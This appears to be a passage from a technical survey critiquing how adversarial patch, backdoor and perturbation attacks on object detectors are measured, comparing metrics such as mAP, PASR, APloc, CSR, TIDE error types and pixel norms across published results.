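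They compared thirteen existing patches, their own new patch (P³A) and a random pattern on eight detectors. The table shows four of the results for YOLOv3, averaged over eight datasets, seven of which show driving scenes. All three adversarial patches in the table were trained on YOLOv2.

| Patch | mAP (%), lower is stronger | ASR (%) | PASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pattern | 87.61 | 12.09 | 16.99 |
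| AdvTshirt | 66.76 | 32.57 | 39.76 |
| T-SEA | 32.22 | 52.28 | 36.16 |
| P³A | 16.45 | 67.40 | 50.24 |

T-SEA is far stronger than AdvTshirt by mAP but slightly weaker by PASR. Of the fifteen patterns, it ranks second by mAP and tenth by PASR. On Faster R-CNN, it again has the second-lowest mAP, but its PASR of 26.03 per cent is the lowest of any attack and barely above the random pattern's 23.07. T-SEA evidently degrades many boxes without removing them.

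T-SEA is an extreme case, though. Most of the other patches on YOLOv3 rank in roughly the same order under both measures, so mAP still has some use for vanishing attacks. Cao and colleagues also designed P³A to reduce overlap as well as confidence, which gives it an advantage under their own measure, PASR, but it does not always score higher than T-SEA. On COCO images, their YOLOv3-trained version of P³A had a much lower mAP than T-SEA (24.27 against 47.77) but also a lower PASR (31.62 against 38.88).

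Cao and colleagues define ASR as the share of true objects without a correct detection, which is the false negative rate. PASR is stricter than ASR for each person but more lenient for each image. For the random pattern and AdvTshirt, PASR is higher than ASR, even though hiding a person completely is harder than making the predicted box inaccurate.

The likely reason is that many images show several people. If an attack hides each person independently with probability q, it succeeds on an image of n people with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With q = 0.1, that is 10 per cent for one person, 41 per cent for five and 65 per cent for ten. The same attack will therefore score higher on a dataset with more people per image. Papers that report PASR need to give the random-pattern result too, and preferably the number of people per image.

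### Is any overlap safe?

The rule makes sense for emergency braking. A box on a pedestrian's chest indicates that something is in that direction, and stopping for a badly drawn box does little harm compared with hitting someone. But the car may also need to estimate how far away the person is. If it does this from the height of the box, the 60-pixel box in the earlier example would make the person seem 2.5 times as far away, at 25 metres instead of 10. Radar or lidar could correct the error, but a system that relies on cameras might brake too late.

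The formula also counts any overlapping box, whatever its label or origin. If two people walk side by side and the detector misses one completely, the other person's box may overlap the missed person's by a few pixels. PASR then records a failed attack. A stray false box has the same effect. Matching each box to at most one person, as AP does, would fix this without restoring the 0.5 threshold.

A missed detection in a single image is also weak evidence of a collision, since a camera running at 30 frames per second takes another picture 33 milliseconds later. Cao and colleagues therefore filmed from a car moving at about 7 km/h towards a person wearing a printed patch, and measured the longest run of frames without any detection. P³A hid the person for 69 frames, or 2.3 seconds, compared with 12 frames for AdvPatch, 9 for T-SEA and 5 for another patch, NAP. AdvPatch is much weaker than T-SEA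 by mAP, so the order changes again in this test, although a difference of three frames in a simple road test could easily be chance. For braking, how long detection fails seems more informative than the share of images in which it fails.

Outside driving, the any-overlap rule often measures the wrong thing. Na, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores*, study shops where cameras recognise products and charge customers automatically. They consider three attacks:

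- A hiding attack stops the system from noticing a product, so that a thief can take it.
- A creating attack makes the system see products that aren't there, which corrupts the stock count.
- An altering attack changes a product's label, and with it the price.

PASR would not count the altering attack as a success. Na and colleagues deliberately leave the product's box in place and change only the class probabilities, so the overlap never reaches zero. PASR would not count a creating attack either, because a phantom product has no true box to hide. It could also underrate the hiding attack, since products on a shelf stand close together and a neighbour's box may overlap the stolen item. On the other hand, an IoU threshold of 0.5 may be too strict in a shop, because a small box with the right label could still lead to the right charge.

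Fragmented boxes, which Cao and colleagues treat as harmless, also matter in some settings. If a camera counts visitors and a patch splits one person into three boxes, the count is wrong even though every box overlaps the person.

### When mAP collapses but the objects remain

The gap between mAP and disappearance occurs in backdoor attacks as well as patch attacks, as Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) found in *BadDet+*. In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with a detector's training so that a small pattern, called the trigger, makes it fail later. *BadDet+* retested an earlier attack called UBA, which tries to make any object carrying the trigger vanish by shrinking the object's true box to zero height and width during training.

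Judged by mAP, an attack can look almost completely successful even when the detector still finds most of the objects. On images with triggers, an FCOS detector with UBA's backdoor had an mAP of only 4.89 per cent, but only 28.65 per cent of the objects with triggers lost their correct detection at an IoU of 0.5. The detector often produced duplicate and phantom boxes near the objects, which Dunnett and colleagues attribute to the zero-sized training boxes. A DINO detector with UBA's backdoor had a similarly low mAP of 0.19 per cent, but 97.88 per cent of the objects disappeared.

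The two FCOS figures come from different tests, however. The original UBA test measured mAP with a trigger on every object, while Dunnett and colleagues measured success rate with a trigger on one object at a time. A rough calculation suggests the difference matters. If the detector still found 71 per cent of the objects, an AP near 5 per cent would require a precision of about 7 per cent, or roughly thirteen false boxes for each correct one. Triggers in the same image may interact, and a stricter mAP averaged over IoU thresholds would also lower the score. Measuring both figures on the same images would show how much of the gap comes from false boxes.

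Success rates can also mislead when the goal is a wrong label. BadDet, which BadDet+ builds on, made FCOS detect the attacker's chosen class on 99.45 per cent of the objects with triggers, but FCOS still reported the correct class on 75.94 per cent of them. A car that receives both "stop sign" and "umbrella" for the same object may well stop. Dunnett and colleagues therefore report the true detection rate, which is the share of attacked objects that still receive their original label. BadDet+ had almost the same success rate as BadDet, but a true detection rate of only 2.78 per cent. Adding this rate would strengthen any measure that counts only detections of the chosen label.

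Kang and Baek (2026), in *Fluently Lying*, measure the gap between lost accuracy and lost detections directly. Their quality corruption index (QCI) is

QCI = relative mAP drop − percentage of detections lost

A value near zero means accuracy and the number of boxes fall together. A high positive value means many boxes remain but most are wrong. The paper compares four spiking neural networks, which pass information in brief pulses and can suit low-power chips, with conventional detectors. It uses PGD, a standard attack that takes repeated small steps and keeps every pixel change within ε. APGD is a stronger version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The table shows the results for one spiking detector, EMS-YOLO, and YOLOv3-tiny, a conventional detector with a similar clean score.

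| Detector | Attack | Relative mAP drop (%) | Detections lost (%) | QCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMS-YOLO | PGD, 10 steps, ε = 2/255 | 59.1 | 75.4 | −16.3 |
| EMS-YOLO | PGD, 10 steps, ε = 4/255 | 81.0 | 72.2 | +8.8 |
| EMS-YOLO | PGD, 10 steps, ε = 8/255 | 92.0 | 29.0 | +63.0 |
| EMS-YOLO | APGD, 100 steps, ε = 8/255 | 89.4 | 89.0 | +0.4 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | PGD, 10 steps, ε = 8/255 | 95.9 | 99.6 | −3.7 |

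At ε = 8/255, EMS-YOLO's mAP fell from 0.528 to 0.042, but the detector still produced 71 per cent as many boxes as it did without the attack. Counting only detections would make this attack look much weaker than the one at ε = 2/255, although it reduced accuracy far more.

Only one of the four spiking detectors behaved this way, and the gap almost disappeared under APGD. The attack works by lowering the detector's total confidence, so it's not surprising that most detectors lost boxes. PhantomSponges shows that conventional detectors can also produce many wrong boxes when the attack has a different objective.

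QCI also combines two confidence thresholds. Kang and Baek count detections with a confidence of at least 0.25, but calculate mAP from boxes with a confidence as low as 0.001. AP depends on the order of the confidences, not on their absolute size. If an attack multiplied every confidence by 0.2, no box would reach 0.25, so the detector would report nothing in normal use. But mAP would hardly change as long as the boxes stayed above 0.001, and the QCI would be about −100. This may partly explain the negative value at ε = 2/255, and it means mAP can understate a vanishing attack as well as overstate one.

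### Choosing a measure

The relative mAP drop, reported with the clean and attacked scores, remains a reasonable measure of overall damage. It suits random-output attacks best, because they have no narrower goal. Other attacks also need a second measure that matches the attacker's goal. For benchmarks that cover several goals, Winter and colleagues' APloc and CSR, which separate location errors from labelling errors, can fill this role.

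Most of these measures need only the true boxes and the detector's saved boxes, labels and confidences. If researchers publish this data, others can apply a different rule without running the attack again.

| Attacker's goal | Most suitable measure | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Cause any kind of error | Relative mAP drop | Clean and attacked mAP, and the IoU thresholds |
| Hide objects in general | False negative rate | IoU and confidence thresholds, and the rate on clean images |
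| Hide a pedestrian from a braking system | PASR, or the longest period without detection in a video | The result for a random pattern, and the number of people per image |
| Give an object a chosen label | Share of attacked objects that receive the label | Share that also keep the correct label |
| Add false objects | False share of all predictions, or false boxes per image | Confidence threshold, and recall if real objects should remain |
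| Shift boxes | mAP at several IoU thresholds | Share of objects that keep the correct label |
| Corrupt the output without reducing the number of boxes | QCI | Both of its components, at the same confidence threshold |
| Slow the detector | Processing time per image | Hardware, and the number of boxes that reach NMS |

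## How can location errors be separated from labelling errors?

When an attack cuts a detector's mAP from 76 to 19 per cent, the two scores don't show whether the detector missed the objects or found but mislabelled them. Which error matters more depends on the use. *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020) gives the examples of a tumour scan, where it is essential to know that the tumour exists but someone can correct its outline by hand, and a robot arm, which may fail to grasp an object if the box is slightly off.

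### Sorting a detector's mistakes

Hoiem, Chodpathumwan and Dai (2012), in *Diagnosing Error in Object Detectors*, sorted the most confident false positives of two detectors on VOC2007 by cause: a badly placed or duplicate box, confusion with a similar class, confusion with a dissimilar class, or a box on the background. For one detector, 63 per cent of these errors on animals were confusions with a similar class, such as a cat labelled "dog", and only 9 per cent were boxes on the background. They also calculated how much AP would rise without each type of error. Removing every background error would add only about 0.02 to the AP for animals, on a scale from 0 to 1.

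That method handled missed objects in a separate analysis, and it counted a box that was both misplaced and mislabelled as a plain confusion. Bolya and colleagues built TIDE, an open-source toolbox, to fix both problems. It sorts every false positive and every missed object into six types, and it needs only the true boxes and the detector's saved output. For each type, it corrects those errors alone and recomputes AP:

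ΔAP(type) = AP after correcting that type − original AP

| Error type | What the detector did | How TIDE corrects it |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Placed a box well (IoU of at least 0.5) but gave it the wrong label | Changes the label |
| Localisation | Gave the right label but placed the box badly (IoU from 0.1 to 0.5) | Moves the box onto the object |
| Both | Gave the wrong label and placed the box badly | Deletes the box |
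| Duplicate | Returned a second good box for an object that already had one | Deletes the box |
| Background | Returned a box with an IoU below 0.1 with every object | Deletes the box |
| Missed object | Returned no box that explains the miss as a classification or localisation error | Removes the object from the count of true objects |

In the earlier example of four dogs and six boxes, AP was 0.69. Detection 3 is a background error, and deleting it raises AP to 0.75. Detection 5 is a duplicate that ranks below the last true positive, so deleting it doesn't change AP. Detection 6 is a localisation error because it overlaps dog D with an IoU of only 0.45, and moving the box onto the dog raises AP to 0.85. The localisation error therefore lowers AP the most in this example.

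The two gains, 0.06 and 0.17, add up to less than the missing 0.31, which is a known property of the method. False positives lower precision, so a correction raises the score more once other errors have been removed. If the background box has already been removed, moving detection 6 adds 0.20 instead of 0.17. COCO's analysis tool corrects errors cumulatively, which exaggerates whichever types it corrects last. When Bolya and colleagues swapped the order of two corrections, background errors appeared to matter much less, so TIDE starts from the original detections for each correction.

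Measuring each correction from the original detections can mislead when an attack leaves AP near zero. For example, if an attack relabels 100 dogs as cats and adds 100 phantom dogs with higher confidences, the AP for dogs is 0. Correcting the labels alone raises it to 0.5, but deleting the phantoms alone leaves it at 0 because there are still no true positives. The phantoms therefore have a ΔAP of 0, even though they account for the other half of the loss. For attacked images, it makes sense to report the number of errors of each type as well as the ΔAP for that type.

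TIDE's error types also describe the detector's output, which may not reveal what went wrong inside the network. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) found that TIDE's localisation errors mostly come from failures in the part of the detector that classifies. This can happen when a detector scores a badly placed candidate box higher than a well-placed one, so NMS deletes the well-placed box. ShiftAttack exploits this weakness.

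### Attacking one task at a time

Another approach is to split the attack's loss. Dong, Wei and Lin (2022), in *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector*, test detectors with two attacks defined by Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*:

A_cls(x) = the image within ε of x that maximises the classification loss

A_loc(x) = the image within ε of x that maximises the localisation loss

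A_cls targets labels and A_loc targets boxes, but each attack affects both. Zhang and Wang ran one-step versions of the two attacks, with a maximum pixel change of 8 on the 0–255 scale. They selected candidates that started close to a true object, then measured how many had the right label and how well the predicted boxes overlapped the objects. Each attack reduced both figures. They suggest that such cross-effects arise because the tasks share most of the network and because NMS uses scores and positions together. They took these measurements before NMS, so the shared network is the more likely cause here.

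Dong and colleagues found that A_cls raised the classification loss much more than A_loc raised the localisation loss, and they conclude that classification is the more fragile task. They may be right, but the comparison is weak evidence because one loss is based on the logarithm of a probability and the other on coordinate errors, so equal rises need not mean equal harm. Whichever loss an attack maximises, its effect still has to be measured in the detector's output.

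### APloc and CSR

Winter and colleagues measure the final output with two scores, both at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The first, APloc, is AP with the labels ignored. They replace every label, on true boxes and detections alike, with "object", then compute the AP of this single class in the usual way:

APloc = ∫ P(R) dR, for R from 0 to 1

where P(R) is the precision at recall R.

The classification success ratio (CSR) starts from the true objects. For each object i, find the detections that overlap it with an IoU of at least 0.5, and keep only the most confident. The object's score cᵢ is 1 if that detection has the right label. It is 0 if the label is wrong or if no detection overlaps the object enough. With N true objects in the whole test set,

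CSR = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / N

The table shows both scores for YOLOv3.

| Attack on YOLOv3 | APloc (%) | Relative drop (%) | CSR (%) | Relative drop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6 | – | 85.8 | – |
| EBAD, ε = 30 | 64.1 | 19.5 | 42.0 | 51.0 |
| CAA, ε = 30 | 38.1 | 52.1 | 27.6 | 67.8 |
| OSFD, built on YOLOv3 | 5.2 | 93.5 | 25.6 | 70.2 |
| PhantomSponges | 71.6 | 10.1 | 76.0 | 11.4 |

The results broadly fit the attacks' aims. EBAD, a mislabelling attack, lowers CSR far more than APloc. CAA has a larger effect on APloc, which Winter and colleagues attribute to stray boxes that appear when the attack alters an object's context. OSFD severely lowers both scores, and PhantomSponges has little effect on either.

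EBAD's CSR hardly depends on the attack's strength, probably because EBAD targets one object per image. CSR is 42.1 per cent at ε = 10 and 41.7 per cent at ε = 50. Hoiem and colleagues counted 12,032 objects in the 4,952 images of the VOC2007 test set, or about 2.4 per image. Relabelling one correctly detected object in every image would lower CSR from 85.8 to about 45 per cent, close to the measured value. With seven objects per image, the same attack would lower CSR by only about 14 points.

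Unlike mAP, both scores give each object equal weight. People account for 4,528 of the VOC2007 objects, so they make up 38 per cent of CSR but 5 per cent of mAP. If an attack made a perfect detector mislabel every bus, mAP would fall by at least 5 points and CSR by less than 2.

### CSR also falls when objects disappear

Localisation failures affect CSR, although Winter and colleagues describe it as independent of them. Their formula gives an object with no overlapping box a score of 0, the same as a mislabelled object. The table shows three attacks on a detector that originally found and correctly labelled all 100 objects in a test set, with no false boxes.

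| What the attack does | Objects located | Correctly labelled | CSR (%) | Accuracy among located objects (%) | APloc (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hides 40 objects | 60 | 60 | 60 | 100 | 60 |
| Mislabels 40 objects | 100 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 100 |
| Hides 20 and mislabels 20 | 80 | 60 | 60 | 75 | 80 |

CSR is 60 per cent every time, although the first attack causes no labelling errors at all. It is really a product:

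CSR = share of objects located × accuracy among located objects

Only the accuracy measures labelling alone. APloc helps to estimate it, because AP can't exceed the detector's highest recall (at least when the recall levels are finely spaced). Under EBAD, YOLOv3 must have located at least 64.1 per cent of the objects, so its accuracy among them was at most 42.0 / 64.1, or 65.5 per cent. On clean images its accuracy was at least 85.8 per cent, since accuracy can't be lower than CSR. EBAD therefore reduced accuracy by at least 20 points. By the same reasoning, accuracy under CAA was at most 72.4 per cent.

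For OSFD, the accuracy could be anywhere from 25.6 to 100 per cent. Winter and colleagues take the drop in CSR as a sign that OSFD harms classification as well as localisation. That is plausible for an attack on shared features, but the drop could also be due entirely to objects that YOLOv3 no longer located.

### APloc also falls when false boxes appear

APloc combines missed objects and false alarms in one score. Suppose a detector again starts with 100 perfect detections. If an attack hides 75 of the objects, APloc falls to 25 per cent. It falls by the same amount if the attack leaves all 100 detections alone but adds 300 phantoms with higher confidences in empty parts of the images. CSR differs between the two attacks, at 25 per cent for the first and 100 per cent for the second.

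OSFD's result on YOLOv3 is an example of this. The CSR of 25.6 per cent means that the detector still finds and correctly labels at least a quarter of the objects, so false or badly placed boxes must account for much of the low APloc of 5.2 per cent. Dividing 5.2 points of AP by at least 25.6 points of recall gives a mean precision of about 20 per cent or less, which is roughly four or more bad boxes for each good one. This fits OSFD's method of strengthening the features around an object's edges.

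PhantomSponges is designed to create false boxes, yet it lowers APloc by only 10.1 per cent. Many of these boxes may rank too low to affect AP, and some of the drop may come from real objects that the detector missed as a side effect of the attack.

### Is CSR the same as recall?

Winter and colleagues say CSR is similar to micro-averaged recall, which is the share of all objects, whatever their class, that the detector finds and labels correctly. The two differ slightly because CSR considers only the most confident overlapping box.

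Suppose a detector returns two well-placed boxes for one stop sign, labelled "umbrella" with a confidence of 0.8 and "stop sign" with 0.6. NMS usually keeps both because their labels differ. Recall counts the sign as found, while CSR counts it as mislabelled. CSR is arguably the better measure of whether a mislabelling attack has changed the top-ranked label, while Dunnett and colleagues' true detection rate shows whether the correct label is still present at any rank.

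Recall and CSR can also differ when objects overlap. If a dog is sitting in an armchair, and its box lies entirely inside the chair's box and covers 60 per cent of it, the two true boxes have an IoU of 0.6. Suppose the detector outlines and labels both objects correctly, with a confidence of 0.9 for the chair and 0.8 for the dog. The most confident box overlapping the dog is then the chair's, so CSR is 50 per cent even though recall is 100 per cent. Because even a perfect detector can have a CSR below 100 per cent, a comparison of attacks should start from each detector's CSR on clean images.

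CSR can also be higher than recall. For example, two people might stand close together, each with a box 60 pixels wide and the second box 30 pixels to the right of the first. A single "person" box midway between them has an IoU of 0.6 with each. Only one person counts towards recall, because each detection can match only one object. The definition of CSR has no such limit, so both people would count as correctly labelled. Winter and colleagues promise to release their code upon publication, which should show whether their program applies the limit.

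### Results on other detectors

The two scores, APloc and CSR, are most informative together. Winter and colleagues report both for attacks that transfer to other detectors. Each cell in the table gives the relative drop in APloc, then in CSR, in per cent.

| Detector | CAA, ε = 30 | EBAD, ε = 30, aimed at YOLOv3 | OSFD, built on YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 59.7 / 80.7 | 21.3 / 52.9 | 95.2 / 66.0 |
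| DETR | 35.2 / 28.7 | 20.1 / 34.3 | 93.9 / 66.7 |
| YOLOX | 7.7 / 7.5 | 8.4 / 10.7 | 89.3 / 63.4 |
| DINO | 2.8 / 2.3 | 3.6 / 2.8 | 29.9 / 12.4 |

CAA and EBAD both used YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN as surrogates, and on those detectors they mainly lower CSR. On DETR, which neither attack used as a surrogate, CAA lowers APloc more than CSR. EBAD still lowers CSR more than APloc, but by only 14 points, compared with 32 on Faster R-CNN. A mislabelling attack can apparently become more generally disruptive when it transfers to another detector, and mAP alone would not show this change.

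Winter and colleagues also tested FCOS and Mask R-CNN, but the separate results for these two are unreliable. In the version of 18 February 2026, all sixteen APloc and CSR figures for FCOS are identical to those for Mask R-CNN, although their mAP scores differ widely. This is probably a copying error. Each of the other five detectors has a clean APloc between 0.3 and 3.8 points above its clean mAP. The repeated APloc of 81.6 is 2.7 points above FCOS's mAP but 5.3 points below Mask R-CNN's, so the figures most likely belong to FCOS. That would leave Mask R-CNN without separate results, which would have made a useful comparison with DINO because the two have the same type of transformer backbone.

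The separate scores also help to explain why further training on clean VOC images made YOLOv3 more robust to EBAD. At ε = 10, APloc rose only from 64.7 to 65.6 per cent, while CSR rose from 42.1 to 60.9, so almost all of the improvement was in labelling. The Faster R-CNN result is harder to explain, because mAP rose by 9.1 points in the same test but APloc and CSR each rose by less than 3. Larger gains in rare classes or a better ranking of the correct boxes could produce this pattern.

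Results from training on attacked images give some support to Zhang and Wang's view that locating and labelling objects share weaknesses. After Winter and colleagues trained YOLOv3 on images attacked with EBAD, which targets only labels, the model's APloc under the OSFD attack rose from 5.2 to 39.8 per cent and its CSR from 25.6 to 59.6 per cent. Training on clean images from the same dataset, VOC, left APloc at 5.2 per cent, so the extra images can't account for the gain.

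### A fuller breakdown

A clearer report would give the outcome for every true object, before and after the attack, and count false boxes separately. The table does this for an invented test set of 100 objects, using TIDE's IoU thresholds.

| Outcome | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Right label, IoU of at least 0.5 | 88 | 40 |
| Wrong label only, IoU of at least 0.5 | 5 | 30 |
| Best box has an IoU from 0.1 to 0.5 | 3 | 10 |
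| No box with an IoU of at least 0.1 | 4 | 20 |
| False boxes on the background | 6 | 90 |

The first four rows add up to 100 in each column, so a reader can work out the rest. The detector located 93 objects before the attack and 70 after it. Its labelling accuracy on those objects fell from 95 to 57 per cent. The attack also hid objects and created many false boxes, which neither APloc nor CSR would show on its own. Researchers could also report the average IoU of the located objects, to reveal smaller shifts, and the number of duplicate boxes, for systems that count objects.

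The counts depend on the confidence threshold, so a paper should use the threshold at which the detector would normally run. The paper also needs a rule for boxes that fit both error types. For example, a box labelled "dog" that lies between a dog and a cat could be a misplaced box for the dog or a mislabelled box for the cat. TIDE counts such a box as a localisation error, a choice that Bolya and colleagues call largely arbitrary. Only about 0.78 per cent of Mask R-CNN's predictions on COCO fit both types, but an attack that scatters boxes around objects could make them more common.

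The clean column matters because some apparent errors are faults in the dataset. Bolya and colleagues inspected the 100 most confident background errors that Mask R-CNN made on COCO and traced 57 of them to wrong or ambiguous annotations, such as an object that nobody had labelled. The figure was 32 for localisation errors and 7 for classification errors. Without the clean counts, researchers would wrongly attribute some of these false alarms to the attack.

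## What do pixel-based measures say about the size of a perturbation?

An attacker could defeat any detector by painting the whole image black. Measures of damage alone would rank that attack first, so papers also report how much the attacked image differs from the original. Most calculate this with simple arithmetic on pixel values. The results depend on the size of the image, the scale of the pixel values and the stage at which researchers measure the difference.

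### Six measures of one change

A colour image has three values for each pixel (red, green and blue), usually whole numbers from 0 to 255. In the table, δ is the change in one value and n is the number of values. The example changes every value by 8 in a 500×375 image, which has 187,500 pixels and 562,500 values.

| Measure | Calculation | Result for the example | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
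| L0 | Number of pixels that changed | 187,500 | How much each pixel changed |
| L1 | Sum of all \|δ\| | 4,500,000 | Whether the change is spread out or concentrated |
| L2 | Square root of the sum of all δ² | 6,000 | The largest single change |
| L∞ | Largest \|δ\| | 8 | How many values changed |
| Mean squared error (MSE) | Sum of all δ², divided by n | 64 | The largest single change |
| Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) | 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE) | 30.1 dB | The largest single change |

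PSNR is the only one of the six measures where a higher value means a smaller change. Its scale is logarithmic, so doubling each pixel's change lowers it by about 6 decibels (dB).

Very different changes can have similar scores. Turning a black square of about 14 by 14 pixels white gives roughly the same L2, MSE and PSNR as the example, although the square is obvious and the change in the example is faint. L∞ rises from 8 to 255, while L0 falls to fewer than 200 pixels.

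None of the six measures depends on the pattern of the changes. Adding 8 to every value makes a photograph slightly brighter, while adding 8 to a random half of the values and subtracting 8 from the rest makes it grainy, but all six scores are the same in both cases. The pattern also affects the detector. When Shapira and colleagues replaced the PhantomSponges perturbation with random colours under the same limit, the attack failed and the NMS step even became slightly faster.

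The choice of measure can also change which attack's perturbation looks smallest. Chow and colleagues measured TOG, R-AP, DAG and UEA on the same Faster R-CNN detector. DAG makes the detector mislabel its proposed regions, and UEA uses a trained neural network to generate the perturbation.

| Attack | L∞, with pixel values from 0 to 1 | L2 divided by the number of pixels (×10⁻³) | Share of pixels changed (L0) |
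|---|---|---|---|
| DAG | 0.024 | 0.002 | 0.493 |
| TOG | 0.031 | 0.058 | 0.976 |
| R-AP | 0.082 | 0.010 | 0.531 |
| UEA | 0.343 | 0.191 | 0.959 |

DAG makes the smallest change by all three measures, but TOG comes second by L∞, third by L2 and last by L0.

### Image size and pixel scale

For the same change per pixel, L2 is higher on a larger image. Changing every RGB value by 8 gives an L2 of 6,000 on a 500×375 image and 7,680 on a 640×480 image, while L∞, MSE and PSNR are the same for both. COCO photographs are typically larger than VOC ones, so an attack will tend to have a higher L2 on COCO even if it changes each pixel by the same amount.

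Dividing L2 by the square root of n solves this problem. The result is the root-mean-square (RMS) change, which is 8 for both images. Chow and colleagues divide by the number of pixels instead, which makes changes to large images look too small. The table shows their L2 figures for TOG on four detectors and the RMS change each implies if L2 covers all three colours.

| Detector | Input size | L2 divided by the number of pixels (×10⁻³) | RMS change (levels out of 255) |
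|---|---|---|---|
| SSD300 | 300×300 | 0.120 | 5.3 |
| YOLOv3 | 416×416 | 0.083 | 5.1 |
| SSD512 | 512×512 | 0.070 | 5.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | 600×600 | 0.058 | 5.1 |

In the published figures, TOG seems to need twice as large a change against SSD300 as against Faster R-CNN, almost entirely because the two detectors' input sizes differ.

Papers also differ in their pixel scale. Winter and colleagues measure changes on a scale of 0 to 255, whereas Chow and colleagues use 0 to 1. The main software in Yahn and colleagues' tests of AFOG also uses 0 to 1. An L∞ of 0.031 on the 0–1 scale is about 8 on the 0–255 scale. L1 and L2 are also 255 times larger on the 0–255 scale, and MSE is 65,025 times larger. PSNR stays the same only if the peak value in its formula changes with the scale. Using a peak of 255 with values from 0 to 1 would add 48 dB.

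### What does ε limit?

Winter and colleagues ran several attacks on VOC2007 and measured the resulting images. For each attack, the table shows their measurements and what is limited by ε, the setting for the size of the change.

| Attack and setting | What ε limits | Mean L∞ | Mean L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBAD, ε = 10 | Largest change in the final image | 10.0 | 4,224 |
| EBAD, ε = 30 | Largest change in the final image | 30.0 | 12,339 |
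| CAA, ε = 10 | Each step, according to the paper's equation | 43.5 | 4,797 |
| CAA, ε = 30 | Each step, according to the paper's equation | 56.1 | 9,464 |
| OSFD on YOLOv3, ε = 5 | Largest change, according to the paper | 7.0 | 8,256 |
| PhantomSponges, ε = 70 | L2 of the perturbation | 90.0 | 9,746 |

EBAD is the simplest case. After every step, it reduces any pixel change larger than ε to ε, so the largest change in the final image is exactly ε, which is either 10 or 30.

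Cai and colleagues describe CAA in two conflicting ways. Their equation uses ε as the size of each step, but their text says that they limit the total L∞ to 10, 20 or 30. Winter and colleagues follow the equation. They measured a mean L∞ of 43.5 at ε = 10, so the total cannot have been strictly limited to 10 in those images.

However, the L2 figure doesn't fit the equation well. Taken literally, the equation would change almost every value by 10 in the first step, which gives an L2 of 7,500 on a 500×375 image. The measured average is only 4,797, close to EBAD's. Most values therefore seem to change by about 10 or less, while a few change by much more. Resizing during the attack might cause these outliers, or the released code might differ from the equation.

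The EBAD paper compares EBAD with CAA at supposedly equal limits and repeats the success rates from the CAA paper. If CAA's images also exceeded the limit in the CAA paper's experiments, the comparison understates EBAD's lead.

OSFD has a smaller discrepancy. Ding and colleagues define ε as an L∞ limit, but Winter and colleagues measured an L∞ of 7 at ε = 5. This value was the same for every image, so a fixed cause in the code, such as a conversion between pixel scales, seems more likely than a few stray pixels.

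The PhantomSponges setting of 70 can't be compared directly with EBAD's 10, because it limits L2, the combined size of all the changes. It also appears to use the 0-to-1 scale. On the 0–255 scale, an L2 of 70 would mean an RMS change of less than 0.1 levels in a 500×375 image, but the measured L2 on that scale is 9,746.

Some attacks set no overall limit on how much each pixel value can change. DAG scales each step so that the most affected value moves by a fixed amount, so its total change depends on the number of steps. CAP, a vanishing attack, instead keeps PSNR above a chosen threshold. Readers therefore need measurements of the final images, not just the attack settings, to tell which attack made the smaller change.

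### Resizing and rounding

Even a measurement of the final image can include changes that the attack did not make. OSFD works on resized images. Winter and colleagues measured the L∞ of its perturbations at that size, but returned the images to their original dimensions before measuring L2, so the L2 can include changes caused by resizing.

The two OSFD figures can't both measure only the perturbation. VOC photographs are at most 500 pixels on each side. Changing every value of a 500×500 image by 7 gives an L2 of about 6,060, but the reported average is 8,256. Enlarging a photograph and shrinking it again blurs its edges even without an attack, and this blur probably accounts for much of the difference.

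The spread of the results supports the explanation that blurring from resizing adds to OSFD's L2. Blurring changes detailed photographs more than plain ones, so it should make L2 vary widely between images. OSFD's L2 has a standard deviation of 3,090, compared with 385 for EBAD at ε = 10. OSFD makes the smallest change in the benchmark by L∞, but by L2 its change is about twice as large as that of EBAD at ε = 10. Putting clean images through the same resizing would show how much of OSFD's L2 comes from the attack. Perceptual scores for the resized images need the same check.

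Rounding can also remove part of a perturbation. Attacks usually calculate with fractions, but ordinary image files store whole numbers, so saving the image erases any change smaller than half a level. The figures for DAG imply an RMS change of only about 0.2 levels at an input size of 600×600, so fewer than a fifth of the values can have changed by half a level or more. Saving these images would erase most of the changes, and the attack might stop working. L0 would also fall sharply, because it counts a change of 0.001 the same as a change of 100.

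The safest procedure is to save the attacked image at its original size, reload it, and use that copy to measure both the perturbation and the detector's output.

### The same limit, different amounts of change

Two attacks with the same L∞ limit can change an image by different amounts. Nguyen and colleagues limited TOG, CAA and EBAD to 10 levels out of 255 and reported the PSNR of the results. They also tested two patch attacks, DPatch and DPAttack, without this limit. The table shows their results for Faster R-CNN after ten queries, with the RMS change calculated from each PSNR using the standard formula.

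| Attack | Limit of 10 per value | PSNR (dB) | RMS change (levels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPatch | No | 36.07 | 4.0 |
| CAA | Yes | 33.26 | 5.5 |
| TOG, untargeted | Yes | 32.13 | 6.3 |
| EBAD, two surrogates | Yes | 31.76 | 6.6 |
| DPAttack | No | 25.57 | 13.4 |

An attack that moved every value by the full 10 would have a PSNR of 28.1 dB. On the two detectors tested, the attacks with this limit scored between 31.7 and 33.3 dB, so none came close to moving every value that far. EBAD's MSE was about 40 per cent higher than CAA's. At ε = 10, Winter and colleagues instead found a larger L2 for CAA than for EBAD, which is another sign that the two teams' versions of CAA applied different limits.

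Nguyen and colleagues noticed that EBAD's changes start near the limit of 10 and shrink to about 5 over several steps. Its PSNR is almost the same after one query as after ten, probably because EBAD completes a full round of optimisation before each query.

Their printed formula for PSNR differs from the usual one in two ways. It divides the squared error by the number of pixels but not by the number of colour channels (three), which would lower every score by 4.8 dB. It also uses the brightest value in the image instead of 255, so the score of a dark photograph with a maximum of 128 would fall by another 6 dB. The published scores fit the standard formula better. Under the printed one, EBAD's score would correspond to an RMS change of less than 4 levels, but an RMS change can't be smaller than the average change, which they report as about 5.

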